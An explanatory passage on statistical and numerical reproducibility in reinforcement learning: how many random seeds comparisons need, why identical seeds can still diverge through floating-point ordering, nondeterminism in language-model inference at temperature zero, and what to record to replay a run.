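Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, a common bootstrap test, which resamples the observed results, found a false difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, came closer to 5%.

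They also explained how to choose the number of seeds. In their example, two versions of an algorithm, trained five times each, had average returns of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The standard error of the difference is

√((1,341² + 990²)/5) ≈ 745,

so the difference of 1,382 is 1.85 standard errors. A one-sided Welch test at the 5% level requires about 1.88. If the true difference is 1,382, an experiment with five seeds per version will therefore miss it 51% of the time. With ten seeds, the standard error falls to 527, the difference becomes 2.62 standard errors, and the threshold falls to about 1.74. The chance of missing the difference is then 19%. When Colas and colleagues ran ten seeds of each version, the difference was clear.

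The calculation depends on the estimated spread, and five runs give a poor estimate of it. In another of their examples, underestimating the spread by 40% leads a researcher to choose 7 seeds when the comparison needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs. The researcher should also enter the smallest difference that would matter in practice, because the difference seen in a small pilot may be due to chance.

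Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, applied this reasoning to whole sets of tasks. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games and drew smaller samples from the results. The usual summary, the median across games, needed 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. They also found that the score reported for one method, CURL, was its highest from ten evaluations during training. An older method scored the same way got a much higher result than the one reported for CURL.

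"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommended publishing every run and reporting intervals instead of single numbers. It proposed summarising performance with the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the runs and averages the rest. Like the interquartile range, this mean is stable with few runs but can hide failures, even if a quarter of training runs produce a robot that falls over.

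### Current practice and the cost of doing better

Practice has improved since then. *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Partial Differential Equations* (Botteghi, Tomasetto and Manzoni, 2026) reviews learned controllers for systems such as fluid flows, whose state varies over space and time. According to the review, researchers now typically use 5 to 20 seeds and give the average and standard deviation, but reproducibility is still a significant concern because results often depend on the network and its tuning.

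If one training run in 20 produces a dangerous controller, there is a 77% chance that training with five random seeds will produce none, and even with 20 seeds the chance is 36%.

In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) estimate how much computing a rigorous comparison of algorithms would take. They ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, and treated the results as the true values. They then drew smaller samples and checked how often the usual 95% bootstrap intervals contained those values. They conclude that researchers shouldn't rely on these intervals with fewer than 100 seeds per algorithm and task, and that finding the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more unless it performs far better than the others. Researchers usually run one to five seeds, and running a reliable number would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

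Agarwal and colleagues found similar intervals adequate with about ten seeds per task. Jordan and colleagues instead use the ordinary mean, which keeps the rare bad runs, and require the intervals for all algorithms to be right at once. This standard is more relevant to safety, but few laboratories could meet it on a realistic robot. Even Agarwal and colleagues' study, which used old video games, took 2,400 to 3,600 days of graphics-processor time.

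Jordan and colleagues therefore want researchers to spend less effort ranking algorithms and more on controlled experiments into why an algorithm works. In a small maze, for example, they tested whether exploration methods improve a policy everywhere or only in the places it often visits. Methods that restarted the learner in rarely visited places improved the policy over much more of the maze. Such an experiment still needs repeated runs if it compares averages, but it can use a much simpler task.

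### Why the same seed can give a different run

A seed fixes the random draws but not the order in which a computer does additions. That order can change the result because the computer rounds after each addition. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the first rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Several things can change the order in which a program adds numbers. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and some programs add the partial sums in whatever order the cores finish. The split may also change when the program runs on a different processor, uses a new version of a software library, or processes more inputs at once.

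These differences are usually tiny, but a random draw can turn one into a different action. Suppose a controller brakes at 4 m/s² if its draw is below the probability its network computes, and at 2 m/s² otherwise. If the draw is 0.8000001, a computed probability of 0.8000000 leads to weak braking and one of 0.8000002 to strong braking. The car then reaches a different state in each run, and the runs diverge from there. Collisions can also magnify rounding errors without any random draw, as the simulated steel ball and stack of cubes showed.

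A seed does not control timing, which also causes differences between runs on a real machine. If a controller acts every 10 milliseconds and a calculation takes 11 milliseconds instead of 9, the command arrives late or the next action relies on an older sensor reading.

Such differences also grow during training. Agarwal and colleagues trained one algorithm 100 times on Atari games, then repeated the runs with the same seeds. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. A researcher who compares two training methods using the same seeds therefore can't count on the gain in precision seen in the braking comparison.

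*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short program that sets the seeds for Python and its main numerical libraries and selects deterministic operations where they exist. It warns that these settings can slow training and may not cover every operation.

### Language models at temperature zero

Language models provide the clearest measurement of this problem. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always picks the most likely next token (a word or part of a word), so the same question should always get the same answer. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large model at this setting gave 80 different answers to the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent 1,000 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New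 York City".

A language model's answer to one request depends slightly on how busy the server is. The server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the group changes how the program splits its sums. The researchers rejected the common explanation that the cores finish in an unpredictable order, because the operations that compute the next token don't normally depend on that order, and repeating the same calculation gives the same bits.

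They fixed this by rewriting the basic operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the group. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the job took 55 seconds instead of 26, and 42 after a further improvement.

The same problem can affect a controller. Engineers often test a policy on thousands of simulated robots at once, but the real robot computes one action at a time, so its rounding may differ from the rounding in the test. The problem can also disrupt training. When the lab trained a language model by reinforcement learning, small numerical differences between the program that chose the tokens and the program that updated the policy eventually made the reward collapse. Training went smoothly when the two programs' results matched exactly, or when a standard correction allowed for the mismatch.

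Work in 2026 has concentrated on the remedy's overhead and gaps. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM-42* that one request for a repeatable answer could slow a server handling ten other requests by 56%. Their system generates tokens in the fast, variable way, then recomputes them in groups of fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last one that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no correction. *CoRun* (2026) avoids most of the rewritten operations by padding groups of requests to a fixed shape.

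Answers can change even without other users' requests. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) ran every request alone and examined how answers change when the server reuses stored results from earlier requests. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two settings of the repeatable mode on each of two widely used servers. On one model, three of the four settings gave identical scores for the next token in every comparison. On another, all four produced mismatches in every type of test, although many of these may have been too small to change the chosen token. The team's own system passed all 5,488 comparisons, and computer-checked proofs support its design. It ran faster than one server's repeatable mode but slower than the other's.

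Qin and colleagues guarantee identical results only when the model, number format, platform and software are all fixed. They point out that a system can meet their definition and still give wrong answers.

### What to record

Exact replay lets investigators see what happened in a particular run. A result is statistically reproducible if new runs would lead to the same conclusion. An experiment can have either property without the other. For example, a crash may replay perfectly even if it was a freak event, and a second laboratory may find the same failure rate even if no individual run matches.

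To replay one run, the engineer should record:

- the trained weights, the program version and the settings of any action filter
- the state of every random generator at the start, or preferably the draws themselves, since a new software version may turn the same seed into different numbers
- the processor, library versions and number format
- how many inputs the computer processed at once
- every sensor reading and command, with its time.

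Replaying an ordinary run before any accident happens is worthwhile because it can reveal missing information. If the replayed commands differ from the original ones, the first step where they differ shows where to look.

To let others check a conclusion, the researcher should add the following to the test report described earlier for a single controller:

- the number of trainings, fixed in advance
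- all training, environment and action seeds, including those of failed runs
- the result of every run
- the training settings, and how many others the researcher tried
- how the researcher chose the final policy.

Someone who repeats the study should use new seeds, because rerunning the old ones can show that the program still works but adds no evidence about the method.
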